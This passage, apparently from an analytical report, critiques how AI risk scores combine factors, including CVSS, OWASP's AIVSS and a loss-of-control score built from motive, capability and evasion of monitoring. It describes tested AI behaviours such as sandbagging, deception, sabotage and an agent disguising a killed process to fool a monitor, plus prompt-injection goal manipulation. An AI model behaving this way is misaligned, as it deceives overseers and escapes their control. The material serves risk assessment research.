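| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3, 4 |
| 7 | 6, 8 |
| 8 | 9, 12, 16 |
| 9 | 18, 24 |
| 10 | 27, 36 |
| 11 | 54 |
| 12 | 81 |

Every product in a row is larger than every product in the rows above it, so a company that ranked its systems by adding the ratings would never reverse CBRA's order for any two of them. Multiplying only breaks ties between equal sums, favouring more evenly spread ratings. For example, four 2s score 16, while two 3s and two 1s score 9. On a five-point scale, adding and multiplying can produce opposite rankings. Ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a higher sum than 3, 3, 3 and 2 (12 against 11) but a much lower product (25 against 54).

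The three-level scale has no zero, so no factor can reduce the risk score to zero. A system rated lowest for permission and highest for everything else scores 27, a third of the maximum.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives no numerical cut-offs for converting the product into a tier. It describes the low, medium and high tiers in words, by how bad a failure would be. Cut-offs would be hard to choose because most combinations of ratings give low products. If a company divided the range from 1 to 81 into equal thirds, 70 of the 81 possible combinations would be low, 10 would be medium, and only a system rated 3 on every factor would be high.

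The verbal tiers and the product can also rank systems differently. The paper's examples of high risk include a diagnostic system that recommends treatments, and its examples of medium risk include an agent that negotiates with suppliers and orders stock on its own. The paper gives neither a score. Based on its descriptions of the factors, one could rate the diagnostic system 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy (it only makes recommendations), 2 for permission and 3 for impact, which gives 18. The stock agent might get 2, 3, 2 and 2, which gives 24. The medium-risk system then scores higher than the high-risk one. An assessor who doubted that doctors would check the recommendations could raise the diagnostic system's autonomy rating to 2, which would double its score to 36.

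The Alliance claims that because the factors multiply, small improvements in autonomy guardrails or permissions "can materially compress total vendor risk". This is true of the score, since lowering one rating from 3 to 2 cuts the product by a third and lowering one from 2 to 1 halves it. If the policy agent's autonomy rating dropped from 2 to 1, its score would drop from 54 to 27, while the sum of its ratings would drop only from 11 to 10.

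Lowering a rating by one level is rarely a small improvement. A vendor with a high permission rating might be able to write to live systems or impersonate users. For a medium rating, it would have to be limited to something like targeted changes inside a well-separated part of the network. Shortening the lifetime of login tokens, one of the Alliance's own suggestions, may not change any rating, and so may leave the score the same. The paper also offers no evidence that halving the score halves the expected loss.

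The factors also overlap. The Alliance defines impact as the maximum plausible harm "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so narrowing permissions should lower the impact rating too. If both ratings fell from 3 to 2, the policy agent's score would drop from 54 to 24, a 56% cut from a single change. Consequence in the terrorism formula also depends on the earlier terms, but those terms are probabilities. A permission rating instead describes how much the system can access, which is already a large part of how much harm it could do. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes the four dimensions as "interacting" in its press release, which is a reason to define them more carefully before multiplying them.

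### Motive, capability and evasion

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a formula much like Singer's to AI systems themselves. They study the risk that a system operates outside effective human control and people can't easily regain control. This risk differs from misuse because the harmful motive belongs to the system rather than to a user. They also compared their multiplied score with measured outcomes, which is rarely done for such scores.

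Their loss-of-control score is

*LoC* = *M* × *C* × *E*

where *M* is misaligned motive, *C* is harm-enabling capability and *E* is the ability to evade monitoring. They justify the product by necessity: a system with a harmful motive and high capability but little ability to evade monitoring remains controllable, and one that evades well but can't do much poses limited harm.

Each factor is an average of several aspects, and each aspect averages the results of two or three tasks, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

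- Motive has five aspects: curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).
- Capability has three: autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Evasion has five: situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding ability during tests), deception, persuasion and sabotage.

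This method multiplies averages, so the addition happens inside the product, the reverse of CORTEX. A product is attractive because one zero makes the whole result zero, but averaging the aspects first weakens this effect. A hypothetical model that always knows when someone is monitoring it, but never hides ability, deceives, persuades or sabotages, would have an evasion score of 0.2, the average of 1 and four zeros, although it never evades anything. The models tested showed a milder version of this pattern, averaging 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage.

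Scores of zero are also hard to interpret. Half of the curiosity score is how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, so a model would have to stop asking these useful questions to reach zero. Part of the weapons-knowledge score comes from multiple-choice and true-or-false style questions, so a model without that knowledge could still score above zero by guessing.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and early 2026: five Qwen models from Alibaba, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-k2.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also ran three of the Qwen models with extended reasoning switched off. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which they describe as below a substantial level. But each score is the product of three fractions, so it is smaller than any of them. The geometric means of the three factors are about 0.39 for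 the lowest score and 0.55 for the highest. Many readers would find a typical factor value of 0.55 less reassuring than a score of 0.17.

Two results fit the case for keeping the factors separate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often in the later scenarios, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difference in evasion. In the Qwen models, reasoning raised the motive score by 18% to 33%. The product would rise by the same percentage if the other factors were unchanged, but reasoning generally raised capability too.

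To test whether the score was predictive, the researchers built 20 scenarios with 20 cases each, all in contained environments. Each scenario combined one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion. In one, an agent short of memory might kill a competing process and pass this off as routine optimisation. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, acted as the monitor. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the risky action and the monitor missed it.

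Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. For individual model-scenario pairs, where the score used only the aspects relevant to the scenario, the correlation was 0.57. Within the four groups of scenarios, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

These numbers are encouraging for a score built from cheaper tests, but 13 models is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 is about 0.54 to 0.95. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and five of them come from the same family.

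The scenarios also support a rule that requires several factors at once. A failure requires both a risky action and successful evasion, so a model that never evades can't fail, whatever risky actions it takes. Motive is less clearly necessary. In one example, the system prompt tells the agent to save a hidden copy of an exploit before deleting the original, so a model with no motive of its own could fail just by following instructions.

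None of this tests multiplication in particular, because Huang and colleagues report no comparison with a sum or any other rule. A sum might have done just as well. If three independent factors are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, their sum and product have a correlation of 0.98, too close for a sample of 13 models to distinguish the two rules. Models with one factor near zero and the other two high would distinguish them, because a sum would give those models a middling score and a product would give them a score near zero.

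One experiment comes closer to a test. It applied two risk-reducing measures to Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed in 32% of cases. Extra training aimed at the model's worst motives lowered the failure rate to 25% alone, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it to 30% alone. Using both lowered it to 22%.

If the effects multiply, the combined rate should be 32% × (25 ÷ 32) × (30 ÷ 32), or 23.4%. If they add, it should be 32 − 7 − 2, or 23%. The observed 22% is slightly below both, and with 400 cases and three runs the experiment can't distinguish predictions 0.4 points apart. An experiment with stronger measures could. If each measure had halved the failure rate, multiplying the effects would give 8% for the two together, while adding them would give zero.

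The better-informed monitor may have reduced failures proportionally in two of the four groups of scenarios. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in the competition scenarios and from 22% to 17% in those where several AI systems cooperate. Both are relative cuts of about 23%, although the first is 11 percentage points and the second is 5. But the overall rate fell by only 2 points, so the combined rate in the other two groups must have risen slightly, whereas a uniform reduction in *E* would have lowered the rate in all four.

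Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves the finer interactions between them unexplored. Their evidence supports measuring motive, capability and evasion separately and combining them in some way, but the case for multiplying them still rests on the argument that each factor is necessary.

### Capability and safety scores

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, compares what models can do with how well their safeguards hold up. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss of control. The platform gives models capability scores based on tests of knowledge and skill, safety scores based on measures such as how often they refuse harmful requests, and a risk index for each of the four areas.

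A simple way to multiply two such scores, both out of 100, is

Risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

This is an invented rule, not Concordia's formula. Under it, a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 95 has a risk of 4, while a model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 60 has a risk of 16. The second model is half as capable, but its risk is four times as high because its safeguards let through eight times as much. Similarly, in Concordia's 2025 results, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas, although some of their models were among the strongest on individual capability tests.

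The invented rule gives zero risk to any model with a perfect safety score, and that is too generous. A score of 100 means that the model passed every safety test in the set. It doesn't mean that nobody will find a way round the safeguards, and if the weights are public, users can train the refusals away. A designer could limit the discount:

Risk = capability × (1 − 0.8 × safety ÷ 100)

A perfect safety score now removes 80% of the risk instead of all of it. The two models score almost the same, at 19.2 and 20.8. The new score equals 20% of the capability score plus 80% of the score from the first rule, so some of the capability counts however good the safeguards are. A designer might well want a discount smaller than 80% for open models.

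In the year to its report for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia's highest risk index also rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Percentages like these depend on where the scale's zero is set. On WMDP-Cyber, a test of hacking knowledge with four options per question, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, an increase of 28%. Measured from 25, the score a model would get by guessing, the increase is 44%. Multiplying the capability score by other factors leaves this ambiguity in the risk score.

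Another of Concordia's measures, the "Risk Pareto Frontier", avoids the problem because it needs no formula. It is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Under any rule in which risk rises with capability and falls with safety, the riskiest model must be on this frontier, so a reviewer could start there without deciding how to combine the scores. Most of the models on it in 2025 were reasoning models, which had far higher capability scores than other models and roughly the same safety scores. But the frontier doesn't rank the models on it, so the reviewer still needs a rule for combining the scores to decide whether a very capable model with good safeguards is riskier than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

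## Rules based on alternative routes, weakest factors and thresholds

Multiplying factors together describes a single route to harm on which every step has to succeed, but most harms have several routes. Someone who wants a hospital's patient records could use an AI system to write a phishing email or to break into an unpatched server, and either would be enough.

Take some invented numbers. The phishing route works if the email gets through the filter (probability 0.5) and a member of staff then falls for it (0.4), so it succeeds with probability 0.2. The server route works if there is a flaw to find (0.3) and the attacker can exploit it (0.5), which gives 0.15. An attacker who tries both routes fails only if both fail. If they are independent, that happens with probability 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the chance of at least one success is 0.32. For any number of routes, the chance is

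*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the noisy-OR rule. The assessor multiplies the probabilities of the steps within each route, then uses noisy-OR to combine the routes. An assessor who put all four numbers into noisy-OR would get 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.895, as if getting an email past the filter were enough to steal the records.

Under noisy-OR, blocking one route leaves the others open. If the AI system refused all help with exploits, and the attacker couldn't use them without that help, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 0.32 to 0.2. A route also adds less when the others are already likely to work. Raising the phishing route's probability by 0.1 adds 0.085 to the total. If the attacker also had a bribed insider who succeeded 90% of the time, the same increase would add only 0.0085.

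The routes are rarely independent, because the same security team may defend both and a skilled attacker will do better on both. Without independence, we know only that the chance of at least one route succeeding is between the probability of the most likely route and the sum of all the probabilities, capped at 100%. Here that range is only 20% to 35%, but for ten routes at 20% each it is 20% to 100%, so the noisy-OR answer of 89% depends heavily on assuming independence.

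### Three formulas in CVSS v3.1

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which the security association FIRST published in 2019, contains a noisy-OR, a product and a sum. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*
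- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The exploitability factors are the attack vector (from 0.2 for physical contact to 0.85 for an attack over a network), the complexity of the attack, the privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. (If the effects spread to other components, the scheme uses a different impact curve and multiplies the sum by 1.08.)

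For the easiest kind of flaw to exploit, one high loss gives a score of 7.5, a second adds 1.6 points and a third adds 0.7. *C*, *I* and *A* are kinds of damage rather than routes to the same damage, so the noisy-OR derivation doesn't apply to them. The formula keeps the score within a fixed range, but the losses themselves would add up.

Multiplying the exploitability factors is easier to justify, since an attacker has to overcome every obstacle. Exploitability ranges from 3.89 for the easiest flaws to 0.12 for the hardest, a ratio of about 32. But because the last step adds impact to exploitability, a flaw with three high losses still scores 6.0 when it is as hard to exploit as the scheme allows. A special rule sets the score to zero if impact is zero. Without it, a flaw that did no damage could score 3.9 for being easy to exploit. Data would be needed to determine whether the scores predict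 real attacks.

### AIVSS and the uplift from agent traits

In March 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. It raises the CVSS score of a technical flaw according to what kind of agent has the flaw. The input must be a CVSS 4.0 score because OWASP considers the metrics in version 3.1 too different.

An assessor rates ten traits of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how far it acts without human approval
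- the breadth and privilege of its tools (a form of system access)
- how far natural language controls it
- its use of context
- its unpredictability
- its opacity
- its memory
- its ability to change identity
- its coordination with other agents
- its ability to modify itself

The sum of these ratings goes into two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

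AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the uplift from the traits. The threat multiplier, the closest thing in AIVSS to a misuse factor, is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often plain-language prompts and other AI systems can turn a published demonstration into a working attack.

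To see what kind of rule this is, write *b* for CVSS ÷ 10, *f* for the factor sum ÷ 10 and *t* for the threat multiplier. Before mitigation,

CVSS + AARS = 10*b* + 10(1 − *b*)*ft*

= 10(*b* + *ft* − *bft*)

= 10[1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *ft*)]

AIVSS is a noisy-OR rule with two routes, the flaw and the agent's traits. The traits therefore add less to the score when the flaw is severe, as OWASP's worked examples show.

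| OWASP's case | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.44 | 9.7 |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.96 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.98 | 7.1 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.52 | 9.9 |

The top three cases have the same factor sum, but the uplift is 11 times as large for goal manipulation as for the supply chain attack. The tool-misuse agent has more of the risky traits than any of those three but gains only 0.52.

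That seems inconsistent with OWASP's description of agent traits as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. Its example is a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool and catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. By that description, the traits should matter most when the flaw is severe. A hypothetical rule that works this way is CVSS × (1 + *ft*) ÷ 2, which stays within 10. With a factor sum of 6.5, the traits would add 2.9 points to the score for the supply chain attack and 0.7 to the score for goal manipulation.

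The agent traits make no difference to the priority of the tool-misuse case. It is Critical (9.0 or more) both before and after the uplift, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. OWASP could reply that a scale ending at 10 has little room at the top, and it does warn that a point there may represent more harm than a point in the middle, but assessors who follow the equivalence rule would ignore that difference.

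OWASP also says that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the ranking of flaws. In its ten cases, the uplift reverses only one pair, impersonation and cascading failures, and both are then rated Critical. Its larger effect is to raise the scores. By CVSS alone, three of the ten cases are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

#### A high score without tools

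In the goal-manipulation case, an attacker uses a series of prompts to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant gives inaccurate answers, which the monitoring doesn't detect. OWASP rates its tools at 0, its autonomy at 0.5, and six of the other traits at 1, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the CVSS score from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High).

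Months of subtly wrong answers could do real harm, which CVSS may well understate. Still, the formula gives very little weight to the assistant's inability to act on anything. Raising its tools rating from 0 to 1, which means broad control of something like cloud servers or databases, would add only 0.77 to the score. An assessor would presumably raise the CVSS score too, since a manipulated agent could then damage other systems. In cases like this one, OWASP favors limiting the agent over patching the flaw. One of its suggestions is to reduce the scope of the agent's tools, but this assistant's scope is already zero.

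The preference for limiting the agent follows from the formula. If a patch brought the CVSS score down from 2.1 to 0, AIVSS would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3. With a CVSS score of zero, AIVSS before mitigation is 10*ft*, so an agent with every trait at 1 scores 9.7 for a flaw with no impact. Nobody would report such a flaw, but one with a CVSS score just above zero would get about the same AIVSS score. AIVSS has no counterpart to the CVSS v3.1 rule that sets the score to zero when there is no impact.

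#### The mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. OWASP says the factor goes no lower because no mitigation can remove all the risk that agent traits contribute, and because agents behave in emergent and unpredictable ways that even validated safeguards can't fully anticipate. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional anchor. The designers agreed on it by consensus and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

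The reasons concern agent traits, but the factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", yet strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse case's score to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4.

Strong mitigation caps the score at 6.7, and the High band starts at 7.0, so a flaw with strong safeguards is rated Medium at worst. No flaw with partial safeguards can be rated Critical. The rating therefore depends more on whether the assessor chooses "partial" or "strong" than on most of the ten traits.

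### Multiplying safety scores

Multiplying safety scores has the opposite effect from multiplying risk scores. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, published in September 2026, describe a public dashboard that scores models on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. A group called EuroSafeAI built it, and it is not an official EU tool. A higher score means a safer model. Users can set how much capability counts, through the weight *w* in

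score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

where *s* is the model's safety score and *c* is its capability on a general index, both out of 100. At *w* = 0 only behaviour in the safety tests counts, and at *w* = 1 only capability does.

The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which looks like a rule that needs both factors. To see what it does to risk, write *h* for the unsafe share, 1 − *s* ÷ 100, and *k* for *c* ÷ 100. Then

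risk = 1 − score ÷ 100 = 1 − (1 − *h*)^(1 − *w*) × (1 − *k*)^*w*

This is a weighted noisy-OR, so either bad behavior or high capability is enough for a model to count as risky. With any *w* below 1, a model that fails every safety test gets the worst possible score even if it is too weak to help anyone do harm.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 55, and another has 30 and 10. With *w* at 0.5, the dashboard formula gives the capable model √(80 × 45) = 60 and the weak one √(30 × 90), or about 52, so the weak model ranks as riskier. Multiplying capability by the unsafe share gives 11 and 7, so the capable model ranks as riskier. For misuse, the second ranking makes more sense, because a model that complies with harmful requests but can't do much is little use to an attacker.

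The dashboard is meant to show people how such choices change the ranking, but in a survey of 21 users, participants were less confident about how the weights affect rankings than about what the score means.

A formula's name can hide the same reversal. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score for AI incidents that threaten democracy. It has four factors from 0 to 1, namely impact (*I*), exploitability (*E*), replicability (*R*) and exposure of the population (*X*), with weights that add up to 1. One version is a weighted average. The other, which they call "multiplicative", is

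*S* = 1 − (1 − *I*)^(*w*₁) × (1 − *E*)^(*w*₂) × (1 − *R*)^(*w*₃) × (1 − *X*)^(*w*₄)

They describe the formula as "superadditive" and recommend it when factors amplify one another, but each factor adds less to the score when the others are high. With equal weights, an impact of 0.8 and zeros elsewhere give a score of 0.33, and so does an exploitability of 0.8 alone. With both at 0.8, the score is 0.55, whereas a superadditive rule would give more than 0.66, the sum of the separate scores.

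The formula never gives less than the weighted average (0.40 in this example), which may be what the label was meant to capture. But it gives the maximum score whenever any factor is 1. A harmless incident that reached the entire population would score 1, and the framework lets safety committees suspend a deployment that scores above 0.8. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also propose a version with weights learned from past incidents and a separate term for each pair of factors, which could represent amplification if the data showed it.

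### The weakest factor

When harm needs several things at once, the chance of having all of them can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The minimum rule therefore gives an upper bound, whether or not the factors are independent. In the earlier vetting example, multiplying the factors gave 0.2%, and the true figure was 1%. The minimum, 2%, would be correct if everyone the system could help also got past vetting.

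When all the factors are necessary, their minimum is a cautious upper limit on the combined probability, and their product is the combined probability if they are independent. The gap between the two widens as factors are added. With five factors at 0.5, the minimum is still 0.5 but the product is about 0.03.

This argument holds only if the scores are probabilities. If they are ratings, taking the minimum also requires a 0.5 for capability to be comparable in some sense to a 0.5 for user access, because the rule uses the lower score.

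Because only the lowest factor counts, the minimum can also hide a growing danger. Suppose the developer of the invented system A had raised its capability from 0.2 to 0.9 over several versions while keeping user access at 0.1. The score would have stayed at 0.1 throughout, so a team that tracked only the score would have had no warning of the growing danger. If the developer then raised access to 0.7, the score would jump to 0.6, the value of the misuse factor.

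Taking the lowest of several *safety* scores is a different rule, because the lowest safety score is the highest risk. The dashboard's published results for AI companies show why someone might want it. The overall score matches a plain average of the four risk areas:

| Company | Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Average | Lowest |
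|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 48.1 |

xAI is very slightly safer on average, but Z.ai is clearly safer on the lowest score. The average lets xAI's result on cyber offence make up for its result on manipulation, though the people harmed by one are hardly helped by the other.

Emmerson and colleagues offer a worst-case scoring option that applies within each test item. They put each item to a model in several reworded forms and in a simulated work setting with documents and a conversation history. The average option counts every response, while the worst-case option counts only the least safe response to each item and then averages across items. Across 18 models, scores dropped by 14 to 37 points.

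Some drop from the average score to the worst-case score was inevitable. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, independently, on each of five versions of an item. Its average score is 90, but it passes all five versions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. This is noisy-OR again, with each version as another route to failure. The worst-case score is the relevant one when an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, but it depends on how many versions the testers try. With ten versions, the same model would score 35.

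### Thresholds

Under a threshold rule, the tier changes only when a factor, or every factor in a set, passes a fixed level, so the rule does not make fine distinctions. Each tier usually comes with a required response.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applies a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. They begin with unacceptable outcomes (the red lines) and work back to concrete scenarios that could lead to them (the yellow lines). Each scenario is a specific combination of the framework's three dimensions, which are environment, threat source and capability. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend its development or deployment.

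Here, a scenario requires all three of its elements, and one complete scenario is enough to cause concern. Suppose a list has only two scenarios: a criminal group using an agent that has network access and can write exploits, and a lone novice using a public chatbot that can coach laboratory work. A model that can coach laboratory work but is available only to vetted staff inside a company completes neither scenario. Under a sum or noisy-OR, its capability would still raise its risk score.

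The weakness of this approach is that a combination missing from the list can't trigger the alarm. The published tests also provide much more evidence about capability than about the environment or the threat source. They give models from mid-2025 tasks such as breaking into a server to find a hidden string, and they report zones by type of experiment rather than by deployment.

#### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

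Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which the company published in October 2025, is simple enough for a developer to apply without any numbers. It concerns prompt injection and lists three properties that an agent might have within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these. If it needs all three, it shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The reasoning is that harm follows a single route, in which an attacker has to get instructions into the agent, reach something valuable, and then get it out or do damage with it.

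With yes-or-no values, the product and the minimum give the same answer, so either works. In OWASP's goal-manipulation case, AIVSS rates the flaw High, but the assistant passes this rule. It has no external tools, so it can't change other systems or send data out, and therefore has at most two of the properties.

Meta's rule is simple, but it ignores degree. An agent that can read one calendar and an agent that can read every medical record in a hospital both count as having access to private data. Two properties can also be enough for some harms. For example, an agent that reads untrusted web pages and can delete files may do damage even if none of the files are private. Meta presents the rule as a way to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection and doesn't claim that it covers other risks from agents.

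#### Capability thresholds

AI companies' own safety policies mostly rely on thresholds for capability alone. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies by the research organisation METR, defines capability thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the policies typically also include commitments to pause. The details differ between companies, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

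Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. For cyber risk, a model reaches High if it can either automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

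Anthropic's Tier 2 for cyber risk, by contrast, describes a model that completes large operations on its own *and* develops novel attacks. On a literal reading, a model that ran large operations alone using only known techniques would reach OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's Tier 2. It wouldn't fit Tier 1 either, since a Tier 1 model still needs human input for large operations. Anthropic would presumably use its judgement in such a case, but the choice between "and" and "or" within a single threshold can change how a model is classified.

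Leaving user access out of the tier makes sense for some decisions. A highly capable model that nobody is allowed to use still needs protection against theft, and METR's comparison lists the security of model weights as a common element of the policies. If narrow access lowered the tier, the company might relax the security that keeps access narrow. The tier is much less useful for comparing the expected harm from two released models, because it doesn't distinguish a model with ten users from one with ten million.

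Thresholds also let a small difference in score cause a large difference in requirements. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is a capability of 0.70, and a model's true capability is 0.68. If the test has a standard error of 0.05, the model will score above the threshold about 34% of the time. Measurement error could therefore put two nearly identical models on opposite sides of the threshold, and a developer who can choose when to stop testing could stop after a favorable result. An early warning line below the main threshold helps because it triggers further testing before the decision becomes urgent.

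The more tests a rule uses, the more it matters whether one positive result is enough or all the tests must be positive. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a rule that needs only one positive result will raise a false alarm 40% of the time. If the rule needs all ten to be positive, and each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, it will catch only 35% of dangerous models.

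### When access follows from the rating

The methods described so far treat access as a known input to the score. But a developer often chooses who gets access, and may want the rating to guide that choice. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), assigns each tool one of four risk levels based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, then uses that level to determine user access.

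| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

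An API lets people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. Someone who has the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back.

The checks get stricter with each level. If users only have to be identifiable and legitimate, a developer confirms their email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must give a reason for access might have a video call or show a government identity document, and show that they belong to the scientific community. Those who must have a specific project might provide funding documents or name a colleague who can confirm the plans. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexibility, because such checks can shut out legitimate researchers at newer or poorer institutions.

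A developer sets the risk level without a formula, first considering how far the tool could contribute to the listed misuse scenarios. The developer then considers raising the level for certain features, such as training on new experimental data, producing designs unlike anything found in nature, or working across many organisms. A tool that predicts whether proteins interact is an example of level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments is an example of level 4.

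Carter and Butchello acknowledge that risk also depends on how likely someone is to succeed in causing harm with the tool. They recommend a full assessment that also covers attackers, but offer the simpler method because many developers lack the expertise or money for one. Their "risk level" is therefore closer to a capability level.

Leaving access out of the score is an advantage when the score is used to set access. Suppose a developer instead scored tools by capability × user access and restricted any tool above 0.3. An open tool with a capability of 0.8 and access of 1 would score 0.8, so the developer would restrict it. If access fell to 0.2, the score would fall to 0.16 and the rule would allow the developer to reopen the tool, which would return the score to 0.8. RAND's index of biological tools includes availability in its composite score, so using that score to set access could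 produce the same loop. Carter and Butchello avoid this by using only the index's assessment of misuse-relevant capabilities.

Carter and Butchello's table lets developers who offer a tool through an API use the checks for the level below, from level 2 upwards. It therefore treats all API oversight as worth exactly one level. That may be about right if the host screens requests and investigates unusual patterns of use, and too generous if the host only counts queries. Carter and Butchello expect developers to adapt the details, and say that many methods of oversight are still underdeveloped.

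## Ordinal levels and risk matrices

A developer using Carter and Butchello's table looks up a row and does no arithmetic. Many other schemes multiply or add their levels, so the result depends on what the numbers stand for.

Suppose an assessor rates two risks from 1 to 5, for likelihood and then severity. The first is very rare and catastrophic, so it gets (1, 5). The second is a little more likely and moderately bad, so it gets (2, 3). Multiplying the ratings gives 5 and 6, so the second risk ranks higher. If the assessor then relabels the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels keep their order and each risk stays at the same levels, but the products become 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8. The first risk now scores twice as high as the second.

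The levels "rare", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "almost certain" can be numbered from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 16. Neither numbering is more accurate, because the words give the order of the levels but not the distances between them.

### What each scale allows

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by how much their numbers mean. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | What the numbers give | Example | Arithmetic that makes sense |
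|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Severity rated from 1 to 5 | Comparing, median, minimum, maximum |
| Interval | Order and distances, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Celsius | Also differences and averages |
| Ratio | Order, distances and a true zero | Number of users, probability, dollars | Also ratios and products |

Multiplying ratings requires a ratio scale because moving the zero can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example when the scale was renumbered from 0–9 to 1–10.

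Multiplying ordinal ratings, as CBRA does, therefore assumes something that the ratings don't contain. Adding them assumes less, but still too much. Ratings of (1, 4) and (3, 3) add up to 5 and 6. After the same relabelling they add up to 9 and 8, and the order reverses. The minimum and the maximum are safe, provided that every factor uses the same levels, because they only ever pick out one of the ratings. (OWASP's warning that a point near the top of AIVSS may represent more harm concedes that its scale has uneven steps.)

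If one system is at least as high as another on both factors, and higher on one, it ranks higher however the levels are spaced. A five-by-five grid has 300 pairs of different cells, and 200 of them can be ranked this way. For the other 100, including (1, 5) and (2, 3), the ranking depends on how far apart the levels are.

### When adding levels means multiplying

In the first example, the relabelled products were 16 and 8, and the original levels added up to 6 and 5. The two methods agree for a reason. Relabelling turned level *n* into 2^(*n* − 1), so the product for levels *a* and *b* is
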